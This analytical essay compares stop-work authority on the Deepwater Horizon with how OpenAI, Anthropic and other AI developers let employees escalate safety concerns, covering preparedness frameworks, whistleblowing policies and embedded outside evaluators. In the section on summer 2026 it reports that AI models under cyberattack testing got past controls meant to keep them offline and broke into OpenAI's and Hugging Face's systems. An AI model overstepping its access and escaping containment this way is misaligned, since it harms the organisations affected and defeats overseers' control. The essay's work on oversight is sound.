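Some visiting executives had also passed through the crowded control room. One of them, Daun Winslow of Transocean, saw that the crew was confused and asked two senior colleagues to stay and help. One of those colleagues, Randy Ezell, said he left before the reading reached 1,400 psi. Pat O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf, was also on the rig that evening, but the well site leaders did not ask his opinion. Within a week of the accident, the other well site leader, Bob Kaluza, emailed colleagues to defend the bladder effect. When the email reached O'Bryan, he replied with several lines of question marks.

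BP had also hired contractors called mudloggers to watch the well's instruments as a second check on the drilling crew. The day mudlogger objected to the crew moving so much fluid between tanks, which makes a leak harder to spot, but the transfers continued. The night mudlogger was also uneasy about them but did not say so. He worked in a separate, windowless office and had not heard the whole discussion about the test. He assumed the well had passed because the crew had moved on. He later testified that when he phoned to ask why the pumps were starting in an unusual way, the assistant driller gave him a short answer and hung up.

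Shortly before 9 p.m. Vidrine spoke by phone to Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston who had the well's data on his screen. Vidrine said there had been trouble with the test but the crew had resolved it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded from interview summaries that Vidrine wanted to discuss a different cement plug. When Hafle suggested that something might be wrong with the test, Vidrine steered him back to the plug.

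BP had passed up an earlier chance to pause. On 17 April John Guide, who managed the well site leaders from Houston, emailed his boss, David Sims, that constant last-minute changes had brought the well site leaders to their wits' end. Sims replied that he had to go to dance practice and they could talk that afternoon. Guide's later emails suggest that his frustration passed, but the commission's investigators saw no reason BP could not have stopped work until the planning caught up.

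### Why nobody stopped the job

Both investigations support the simplest explanation, that the crew did not realise they were in danger. They knew the reading was odd and discussed it for 80 minutes, but the survivors' testimony contains little sign that anyone considered a leak in the cement. The well had passed a different pressure test that morning, and several people had praised the cement work. Vidrine recalled about 50 earlier negative pressure tests and knew of none that had failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calls this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Stop-work authority is little help in such cases, because workers use it only when they think something is unsafe.

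The investigators also agree that the crew had no clear standard for a failed test. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure or formal training for the test, and the most detailed written instructions for that day said only to "conduct negative test" after pumping set amounts of fluid. Nobody had worked out what pressures or volumes to expect. "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails," Kaluza told BP's interviewers. Page-Bottorff argues in *The Role of Ambiguity in Stop-Work Authority* that unclear situations like this one are especially risky where a company relies on stop-work authority.

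The National Academies found that apparently nobody in authority onshore had to examine the results before work could continue. A BP executive told the commission that calling for help was "sort of the behavior that we expect from people", but he did not know whether it was company policy.

There is also strong evidence that deference to Anderson was a factor. His last appraisal had praised his judgment, and Kaluza reasoned that if Anderson had seen the effect so often, it must be real. The deference was to Anderson's experience rather than his rank, since the decision belonged to BP's well site leaders. Telling junior staff that they may challenge their seniors would therefore not have addressed it.

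The evidence that people relied on one another is less direct. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill warned that making everyone accountable can work for stop-work authority but can also leave nobody feeling responsible for larger hazards, such as a blowout. Its investigators thought the men had decided as a group, and that their wish for consensus had probably blurred who was responsible for what. Afterwards, BP maintained that Transocean's crew was competent to interpret the test, while Transocean said its men were tradesmen who could not be expected to interpret it. In mathematical models of such situations, each person becomes less likely to act as more people are able to.

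Cost is the hardest reason to assess. The rig cost BP about $533,000 a day. The well was at least 38 days late, and BP had spent more than $142 million on it after originally planning to spend $96 million. The commission's investigators thought it reasonable to infer that these overruns had affected decisions, perhaps unconsciously, but nearly everyone involved denied feeling any extra pressure. The 80-minute discussion used about $30,000 of rig time, so the crew was evidently willing to spend some money on the question. Cost probably had more influence on earlier choices, such as using leftover fluid and not adding another barrier to the well.

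The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also considered tiredness and the distraction of the executives' visit, but could neither show that they had contributed nor rule them out. Revette was on the 20th of 21 consecutive 12-hour shifts.

### How often workers step in

Workers elsewhere also often leave this authority unused. *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011) reports an anonymous online survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, which Phillip Ragain and colleagues at the RAD Group, a training consultancy, ran in 2010. Although 97% said their company let them stop unsafe work, they stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw.

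When asked their usual reason for not intervening, about 25% of survey respondents said the other person would become defensive or angry, and about 20% said it would make no difference. Both beliefs had some basis. Respondents reported that 27% of interventions met with defensiveness and 16% with anger. In about a fifth of cases the other person did not stop, and more than half the time people later went back to the unsafe behaviour.

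Workers also misjudged one another. When asked why others act unsafely, 82% said it was usually to avoid extra effort. Only 8% gave that reason for their own unsafe acts, while 59% said they usually had not realised the act was unsafe. A worker who assumes a colleague is being lazy will probably start by accusing them, when a warning would be enough.

These figures depend on how people remember their own behaviour, and the authors sell training of the kind they recommend. The 39% is the share of unsafe acts that people in the survey challenged, so Safety+Health was wrong to report later that more than 60% of workers said they would not speak up. Most people may speak up on some occasions and not on others. Confronting a colleague who has skipped a safety step is also different from questioning a test that a whole group has talked itself into accepting.

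According to ISHN, another trade magazine, Ragain has since argued that stop-work authority removes only the fear of formal punishment and leaves other obstacles, such as deadlines, in place. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) makes a similar point, citing focus-group research which found that stop-work policies and assertiveness training may miss the most common influences on whether people stop.

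Federal offshore safety rules nevertheless adopted stop-work authority after the accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) criticises the rules for not requiring contractors to participate. It also examines how the authority affects workers' liability, since a worker who has the right to stop a job may be partly blamed for not using it.

### Copying the rule at an AI developer

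In an online forum discussion of AI developers' internal safety practices, one participant asked whether leading developers could adopt something like stop-work authority. Another replied that this was their dream but was still several steps away.

BP had already announced that anyone could stop the job, which is easier than writing down before each test what counts as a pass, a failure and an invalid result. The rig's crew had two readings that could not both be right and accepted the reassuring one. An AI developer could make the same mistake by rerunning a worrying test with different settings and keeping the less worrying result. It could instead treat conflicting results as a failure until someone has explained them.

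Lambert was a trainee and could hardly have declared the well unsafe, but he could have asked someone onshore to look at a number he did not understand. AI developers should likewise let staff force a review of any important result that nobody can properly explain, without claiming that the model is dangerous.

The reviewer should come from outside the group that has been arguing about the result. Four of BP's onshore managers and engineers said they would have rejected the bladder effect as an explanation and insisted on more tests. They had an incentive to say this after the disaster, but the commission's investigators believed them, and O'Bryan's question marks support their account. The reviewer also has to examine the evidence before work continues. Hafle had the data in front of him, but he heard about the problem in passing, after the crew had moved on, from someone who said it was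 solved.

Even a well-designed trigger right might not have saved the Deepwater Horizon, because somebody would still have had to use it. Vidrine already had the power to stop the job and talked himself out of his doubts. BP has since required a call to shore for these tests, whether or not the readings look odd. An AI developer could likewise send the results of its most important safety tests to an independent reviewer every time, and keep the trigger right for problems routine checks do not cover.

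## OpenAI: concerns are routed to the decision makers

BP now requires a call to shore after every negative pressure test, and OpenAI has a similar routine check for its models. Before a release, an internal group reads the results of the most important safety tests, whether or not anyone is worried about them. But an employee who thinks the group relied on a bad result cannot make the group review it again. OpenAI promises to consider the concern and send it to the right people, who decide what to do.

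### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals only with severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of these areas needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

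Staff run automated tests on each new model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as trials with outside experts. For a model over a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger ones.

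The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. This person also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, whose decision is final within the group. The chief executive can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI explains that the group must not be able to "filibuster".

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand information. The board can reverse a decision, but only if it learns of the problem in time. A board depends on its executives for information, and Helen Toner has complained about what Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors.

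OpenAI's chief executive can release a model even if the Safety Advisory Group declines to recommend it. The group is therefore much weaker than a Qualified Person, who can keep a batch of medicine off the market by declining to sign.

Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, apart from highly sensitive details. The engineer who found the crashed cyberattack test could use the summary to check whether the group knew about the crashes. OpenAI also has a fast track for urgent reports to the group, for instance when its understanding of a model's safety suddenly changes. The engineer's discovery fits that example well, but the framework does not give individual employees a right to use the fast track.

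### An old framework for a new model

The current version of the framework dates from April 2025, though most of it goes back to December 2023, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework.

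OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version yet, so the April 2025 text appears to be the latest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September) still used the existing thresholds to judge Astra, the company's next major model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) says OpenAI was "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices for training. That framework may or may not be the new version.

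In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold, but Astra seems to have reached one before the update.

### Two kinds of report

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after criticism of agreements that restricted what departing staff could say about the company. The January 2026 revision expanded the policy from three pages to 13, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns.

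The new policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and gives credible allegations to an investigation team, which collects documents and interviews people to establish whether anyone broke a rule. Whoever made the report gets an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. Certain issues may also go to the board's Audit Committee (OpenAI, 2026).

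An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and new risks from a more capable model. The company would like staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussion. If that does not work, or it makes them uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team directly or through an anonymous reporting line.

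Compliance then consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or take it no further if it concludes that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI stresses that the process is "not considered a formal investigation in nature".

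Compliance checks how colleagues made a decision, which can be quite different from checking whether the model is safe. This works well for some concerns. If the Safety Advisory Group never heard that a test had crashed, Compliance should notice that the group lacked important information and send the case back. Such a check might also have helped at Google, where a recommendation to delay Bard was reportedly left out of the document that went to senior leaders. It helps much less when an employee thinks the decision makers had all the evidence but misjudged it.

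OpenAI encourages staff to apply a similar test to their own doubts. The company writes that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong if the decision had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. This is reasonable advice for most office disagreements, but the men on the Deepwater Horizon reasoned unsoundly even though they meant well and debated at length.

OpenAI is less clear about what happens when someone reports a breach of the Preparedness Framework itself. In the framework, it promises to "track and appropriately investigate" such reports. The newer policy lists noncompliance with the framework as an AI safety concern, which Compliance reviews, but counts an intentional violation of OpenAI's AI safety policies as misconduct, which leads to an investigation. An employee who discovers that a colleague skipped a test may not know whether the colleague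 did so deliberately. OpenAI could remove the confusion by promising to investigate every reported breach of the framework.

### The six questions, and a broken test

The table applies the six questions from the start of this reference to both kinds of report.

| Question | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for OpenAI | The same people |
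| On what grounds? | A reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred | A reasonable belief that a safety concern needs more attention |
| What happens by default? | An investigation, if the allegation is credible | A review by Compliance, with no hold on the release |
| Who decides? | Investigators, who agree the outcome with a manager | Compliance and experts, unless they escalate the concern |
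| How fast? | Acknowledgement in two business days, update within 30 days | No target beyond "timely consideration" |
| What protects the person? | Ban on retaliation, anonymous reporting, and follow-up in some cases | Ban on retaliation and anonymous reporting |

OpenAI does well on the first two questions. A contractor with an honest worry can start the process without proving anything. But Compliance then decides whether the Safety Advisory Group hears about the concern, the group decides what to recommend, and the chief executive decides whether to follow the recommendation. No employee can force the group to review a model again or pause the release during that review.

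Suppose the engineer with the crashed test works at OpenAI and contacts Compliance on Tuesday, two days before the launch. If Compliance followed its target times for misconduct reports, it might not acknowledge the message until Thursday, and the 30-day update would arrive about four weeks after the model's release. A sensible compliance officer would probably phone the head of testing within the hour, and the rerun might start that afternoon. But if the officer is busy, or accepts an assurance that the effect is small, the launch goes ahead.

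The engineer might try two other routes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company detects AI safety incidents, which staff then triage and investigate as appropriate. This route suits someone who has seen a model do something dangerous, but a faulty test may not qualify as an incident. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI has also committed to carry out a new assessment and update its published risk report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. An employee could supply those grounds, but OpenAI would judge whether they were reasonable.

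### Why OpenAI prefers discussion

The company handles safety concerns through ordinary discussion because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". The importance of the crashed test, for example, depends on what other tests found, how strong the safeguards are and who will have access to the model. An investigator who usually deals with fraud or harassment could not weigh these factors. A formal investigation might also make a colleague feel accused over an honest technical choice, and engineers who expect that reaction may become reluctant to question one another's work.

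These are good reasons to keep misconduct investigators away from technical disputes, but they do not explain why the employee has no right to an answer before launch. If a concern needs context, OpenAI could send it straight to people who have it, including the Safety Advisory Group, and require a written reply by a set date, all without accusing anyone of misconduct.

OpenAI has a stronger argument for some kind of filter, though its policy does not make it. The policy's examples of safety concerns also include biased outputs and features that could enable misinformation. A group set up to prevent thousands of deaths would soon be overloaded if every employee could send it every such concern. OpenAI could avoid this by limiting a trigger right to the severe harms in the Preparedness Framework and leaving everything else to Compliance.

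AIWI's assessment was fairly positive. It had reviewed the 2024 policy and discussed its findings with OpenAI, which replied that it was already working on a revision. In a preliminary reading of the new version, AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. It also pointed out that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs, so OpenAI was attracting criticism partly because it had published its own.

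AIWI still found several gaps. It could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department, human resources and senior executives. The policy has no appeal process for employees who disagree with the outcome and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not commit to reporting how well the system works. AIWI accepted that the company may do some of these things without writing them down.

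The lack of an appeal is probably the most important gap for an employee who wants a second review. If staff could take an unresolved concern to the board's committee, and the committee had to answer before launch, they would have something close to the right to trigger a review. It would be even easier for OpenAI to publish how many safety concerns Compliance receives each year, how many reach the Safety Advisory Group, how long they take and how often they change a release. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Compliance escalates most of the serious concerns or hardly any.

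OpenAI's written policy defines retaliation broadly, covering dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which can be hard to distinguish from retaliation in disputes over dismissals, such as those of autumn 2026. AIWI also doubted whether employees could enforce the company's promise in court where no whistleblower law protects them.

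### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of several models when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Four other services, which OpenAI did not name, were also affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

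OpenAI discloses in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident over related problems. The leaders in charge did not realise how significant the earlier behaviour was. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days.

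Routing a concern to the decision makers works only if someone recognises it as a concern and knows who will need it. In May, the team could hardly have known which leaders would be handling a security incident in July. The right to force a safety review might not have helped either, if the team thought the fault was minor. A more promising remedy is to record any unexplained behaviour where the people handling the next incident will look.

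OpenAI's next warning came from its own tests. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

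These expensive decisions are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes stop work for safety reasons. But management made them, and an employee might reasonably have thought they did not go far enough. When a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue under its new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as what the framework required, and that may be right if the new requirements count as those safeguards and standards. An employee who disagreed could have told Compliance that OpenAI was breaking its own framework, but Compliance might then have passed the concern to the leaders who had made the decision.

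A report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team is disputed. The framework gives the power to recommend and approve releases to the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive, so the decision process could continue without a team of that name. The group's advice would still depend on someone doing the tests well.

### A timed pause for alerts, but not for employees

OpenAI introduced one rule that summer that makes pausing the default, unlike its policy on employees' concerns. If an automated system raises a top-priority alert about a model's behaviour and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

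Uncertainty therefore favours stopping, much as a Toyota assembly line stops if the team leader has not solved the problem by the time the line reaches the fixed position. But if an employee raises a concern and Compliance is still consulting experts about it on launch day, the policy does not delay the release, so uncertainty favours going ahead.

There are sensible reasons to treat alerts and concerns differently. A top-priority alert means that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, and the damage could spread within minutes. Pausing a training run or a test mostly affects researchers, while delaying a launch also affects customers and revenue. Employees' concerns also vary far more in seriousness, and automatically holding a release for every concern would let anyone delay it over something as minor as the chatbot's tone.

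OpenAI could still use an automatic hold for a narrow group of concerns. It could hold a launch whenever an employee identifies a specific fault in a test that the Safety Advisory Group relied on, and lift the hold as soon as a reviewer shows that the fault is not real or could not change the result. If an engineer reports that the tool crashed in 17 of 40 tasks, for example, a colleague can check that in the logs, probably more easily than they could check many alerts.

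However, OpenAI should not copy every part of the 30-minute rule. Under that rule, the research teams whose work may have to stop help decide whether an alert is false. For a release, the judgment would be more credible if it came from someone with no stake in the launch date. That could be a member of the Safety Advisory Group who did not work on the model, or one of the outside organisations that OpenAI intends to involve as it revises its approach.

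## Anthropic: a formal report must be investigated, but the release is not held

Anthropic promises to investigate when an employee reports a possible breach of its safety framework, while OpenAI promises to send an employee's safety concern to the right people. One person at Anthropic can therefore force an investigation but can't hold the release. A concern about a model that has met every written requirement may not qualify as a report.

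### Who approves a release, and who hears about it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still listed by the company as the current version in early December. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by an AI system. A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions to develop or release a model. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, together approve the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify those dangers.

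Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every release. A model launched in between gets a system card, and Anthropic must also publish an analysis of the model's risks if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The company aims to make Risk Reports more thorough than system cards, so a launch between reports may rest on a less thorough assessment.

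Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and ask colleagues to point out weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the officer and the chief executive. Once they have approved the report, they send it, along with their decision and the criticism, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors.

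Anthropic's directors should therefore see staff objections even if the executives disagreed with them, a safeguard that Google seems to have lacked with Bard. But the directors normally see the objections after the decision, and Anthropic does not specify who compiles them or whether that person may shorten them.

The board and the Trust need to approve a Risk Report themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

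Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. This is the closest thing to a trigger right in Anthropic's policy, but it belongs to the trustees, and employees have no formal way under the policy to ask them to use it. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers to comment within 30 days and does not promise to hold any release in the meantime.

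### From an informal question to an investigation

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy on reporting breaches, and it published the new version in March. According to Anthropic, the revision added more ways to report and a route for informal questions about possible violations. An employee who is unsure whether a colleague has broken a rule can now ask before accusing anyone. Many concerns probably never reach even the informal route. One Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that in reality they would just post in whichever Slack channel seemed best.

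An employee making a formal report can sign it or stay anonymous. They can choose who receives it, and the options must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly, take proportionate action if it confirms the breach, and keep a record of the report and the findings.

The board gets an update on these reports every quarter, including those that investigators did not substantiate. Directors can therefore notice if managers have rejected several people's complaints about the same thing. If Anthropic confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

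Anthropic sets no deadline for the investigation beyond "promptly", and an investigation does not pause a release. If an employee files a report on Tuesday about a model due out on Thursday, the investigators may confirm a breach the following week, after the model is already in use. The board might first hear of an unconfirmed report nearly three months later.

Anthropic's leaders do hold releases when they choose to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An employee's report might persuade the leaders to hold a single model, but it cannot force them to. The pause would be a good time to try letting any employee force a review, since reviewing a model that is not about to launch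 would not delay its release.

### What counts as a breach

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its lapses under the first version of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, so they could have understated its ability. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. Only the weak tests seem to matter much for safety, but an employee could have reported the late ones just as easily, because the policy set a deadline.

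Anthropic has since made fewer firm promises about safeguards. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its own plans are now public goals, on which it grades itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post written in a personal capacity, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise them.

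Anthropic says it made the change because, if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but the change also leaves employees with less to report. Someone who noticed a missing safeguard under the old policy could say that the company had broken a promise, whereas now the company may only have missed a goal.

Some firm commitments remain, such as Anthropic's commitment to keep its safeguards in line with its last Risk Report, or track and report any noteworthy change. In August 2026 the company disclosed that filters against bioweapon content had been off for about 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). An engineer who noticed the missing filters could have cited that specific commitment and reported a fact that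 investigators could check in an afternoon.

The engineer with the crashed cyberattack test has a weaker case, because a crash doesn't break any rule. The engineer could argue that a broken test falls short of Anthropic's promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and could reasonably conclude that an honest mistake in one test is not a breach.

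The engineer would have a better way to raise the concern if Anthropic were collecting criticism of a draft Risk Report at the time. A comment about the crashes would then go to the officer and the chief executive, and later to the board and the Trust, without anyone having to decide whether it described a breach. But two days before a launch, there may be no draft to comment on.

Anthropic could close this gap by also allowing formal reports that evidence behind an approval was wrong. This would cover the crashed test, even though everybody had followed the rules, and would still exclude complaints about matters such as the company's general strategy.

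### An officer who may have to investigate a decision of their own

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy and is one of the people who receive reports of breaches. If an employee reports that a model was released without a required safeguard, the officer may be investigating a release they approved. Even a scrupulous officer would find it hard to judge such a report fairly after accepting the arguments for the release.

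Anthropic addresses this in several ways. An employee can send the report to another executive instead. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one member of the board must receive it. This improves on the December 2025 version, which sent such reports to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The quarterly updates also make it harder for an officer to suppress a report. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

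These provisions leave two gaps. The director who receives a report about the officer need not be independent of management, and Amodei, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the officer, is also a director. It is also unclear when a report about a model becomes a report about the officer. For example, a report that a test was broken and the release should not have gone ahead is arguably about whoever approved the release, as well as about the test. Anthropic could close both gaps with a rule that nobody who approved a release may investigate a report about it.

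### Two hundred people who see the whole Risk Report

Anthropic must share the final, unredacted version of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, it had to share that version with all staff with regular security clearance. The company said some information is now too sensitive to share that widely, especially as the company grows. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with as few redactions as possible.

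Somebody is more likely to recognise a mistake when a report has many readers. If each of 200 readers independently had a 1% chance of spotting and reporting a particular error, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87%. With 20 readers it would be 18%. The real figure for 200 readers is probably lower, because they are not independent. If the report describes a crashed test as a normal one, only the few people who saw the logs can tell. Each reader may also assume that one of the other 199 has already raised the problem, much as people on the Deepwater Horizon relied on one another.

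The readers also act as a check on what Anthropic tells the public. If a report covers a model that could automate AI research, and the report's redactions would stop outsiders from judging the risk, Anthropic must get an outside review. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust decides whether the redactions are that severe. Anthropic expects some of the employees who have read the full report to object if the leaders get this wrong, but employees cannot trigger the outside review themselves.

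All this is less valuable because the 200 employees are entitled only to the final report, after the officer and the chief executive have approved it. Anthropic does not specify how many people may criticise the draft, or whether the 200 include the engineers who ran the tests. Sending the unredacted draft to the same people a week before approval would take little effort and make their objections much more useful.

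Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the section on misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Claude may well catch errors that people miss, but it is hardly impartial on that subject.

### Little is known about how often staff use the channel

AIWI commented on the December 2025 version of the reporting policy, so the February revision may have addressed some of its comments. AIWI welcomed the policy's publication. Anthropic was the second large AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI, and in AIWI's view the first to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. It was also the first to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing how well its system works.

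AIWI's main criticism is that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is why its title calls the policy "partial". Anthropic handles illegal conduct and other wrongdoing under separate policies, which it had not published. An employee whose complaint could fall under more than one policy would have to work out which applied. AIWI also wanted to know how far this policy covers contractors and research partners, and what legal basis Anthropic has for describing internal reports as protected from retaliation.

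Figures on the channel's use are scarce. AIWI says Anthropic informally shared some information about it during a review with METR, and urges the company to publish such information regularly. Anthropic already compiles quarterly updates for its board, so publishing a few totals would take very little extra work.

### What other developers promise

None of the safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft published in 2025 lets a single employee force a safety review or hold a release, although companies often revise these documents.

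Google DeepMind's framework makes waiting to release the default for the most dangerous models, but an employee who thinks a safety case is wrong has no power to reopen it. Meta's framework lets the leadership team ask for more tests but gives other staff no right to demand them.

xAI lets employees report breaches of its framework anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. This resembles Anthropic's channel, but without the choice of recipients or the quarterly updates to the board. Microsoft's framework for its most capable models likewise refers employees to the company's general reporting channels. The company's sensitive-use reports come closer to a trigger right, but they are not meant for doubts about a test result.

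Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not published their full whistleblowing policies by December 2025, so their internal arrangements may be better than outsiders can see. But a person deciding whether to take a job, or a regulator deciding whether to step in, can judge only from the published documents.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving outsiders much of the information its own staff have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic has given the six-person team workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

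In a September essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei said embedded evaluators should verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training are safe. His list does not include forcing the company to review a model again or delay one.

The evaluators' main power is to publish. When METR reviewed part of the August Risk Report, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review or redact any of it, though it redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It has no such veto over the embedded team's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

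Anthropic can still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say that material had been redacted. Redaction is heavier partly because evaluators with better access see more that they cannot publish. But readers have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning.

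Publication is also slow compared with a launch, so the model would probably be out before METR published anything. If an engineer told one of METR's evaluators about the crashed test on Tuesday, the evaluator could still raise it with Anthropic's managers that day, and they might well listen to someone who will later write about them.

Anthropic's response to an earlier set of incidents suggests that even a formal outside review does not bring an automatic hold. After unexpected events in its test environments in the summer of 2026, the company committed to working with METR on an independent review. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, then wrote to ask whether Anthropic would hold comparable training runs or deployments until that review was complete. The office would not have needed to ask if the arrangement had included a hold.

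Gyges, a blogger, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also criticises METR for being too small and for its staff's social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses. The point about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Anthropic would damage its reputation if it removed METR, which gives the evaluators some influence but no power to stop anything.

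A law could change this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Legislators who took up the idea of embedded evaluators could give these outsiders the right to trigger a review before release.

### OpenAI's assessors

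OpenAI announced a programme in mid-November 2026, with assessors from four organisations. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but researchers told NPR that the programme was much narrower (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Each organisation works on particular aspects of safety. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

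The rules on conversations matter most to an employee who has doubts. Apollo Research, one of the four, said its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts them without OpenAI's advance approval. The engineer with the crashed test therefore could not privately ask an Apollo assessor whether the fault was serious, and an employee who feared retaliation would probably not ask at all.

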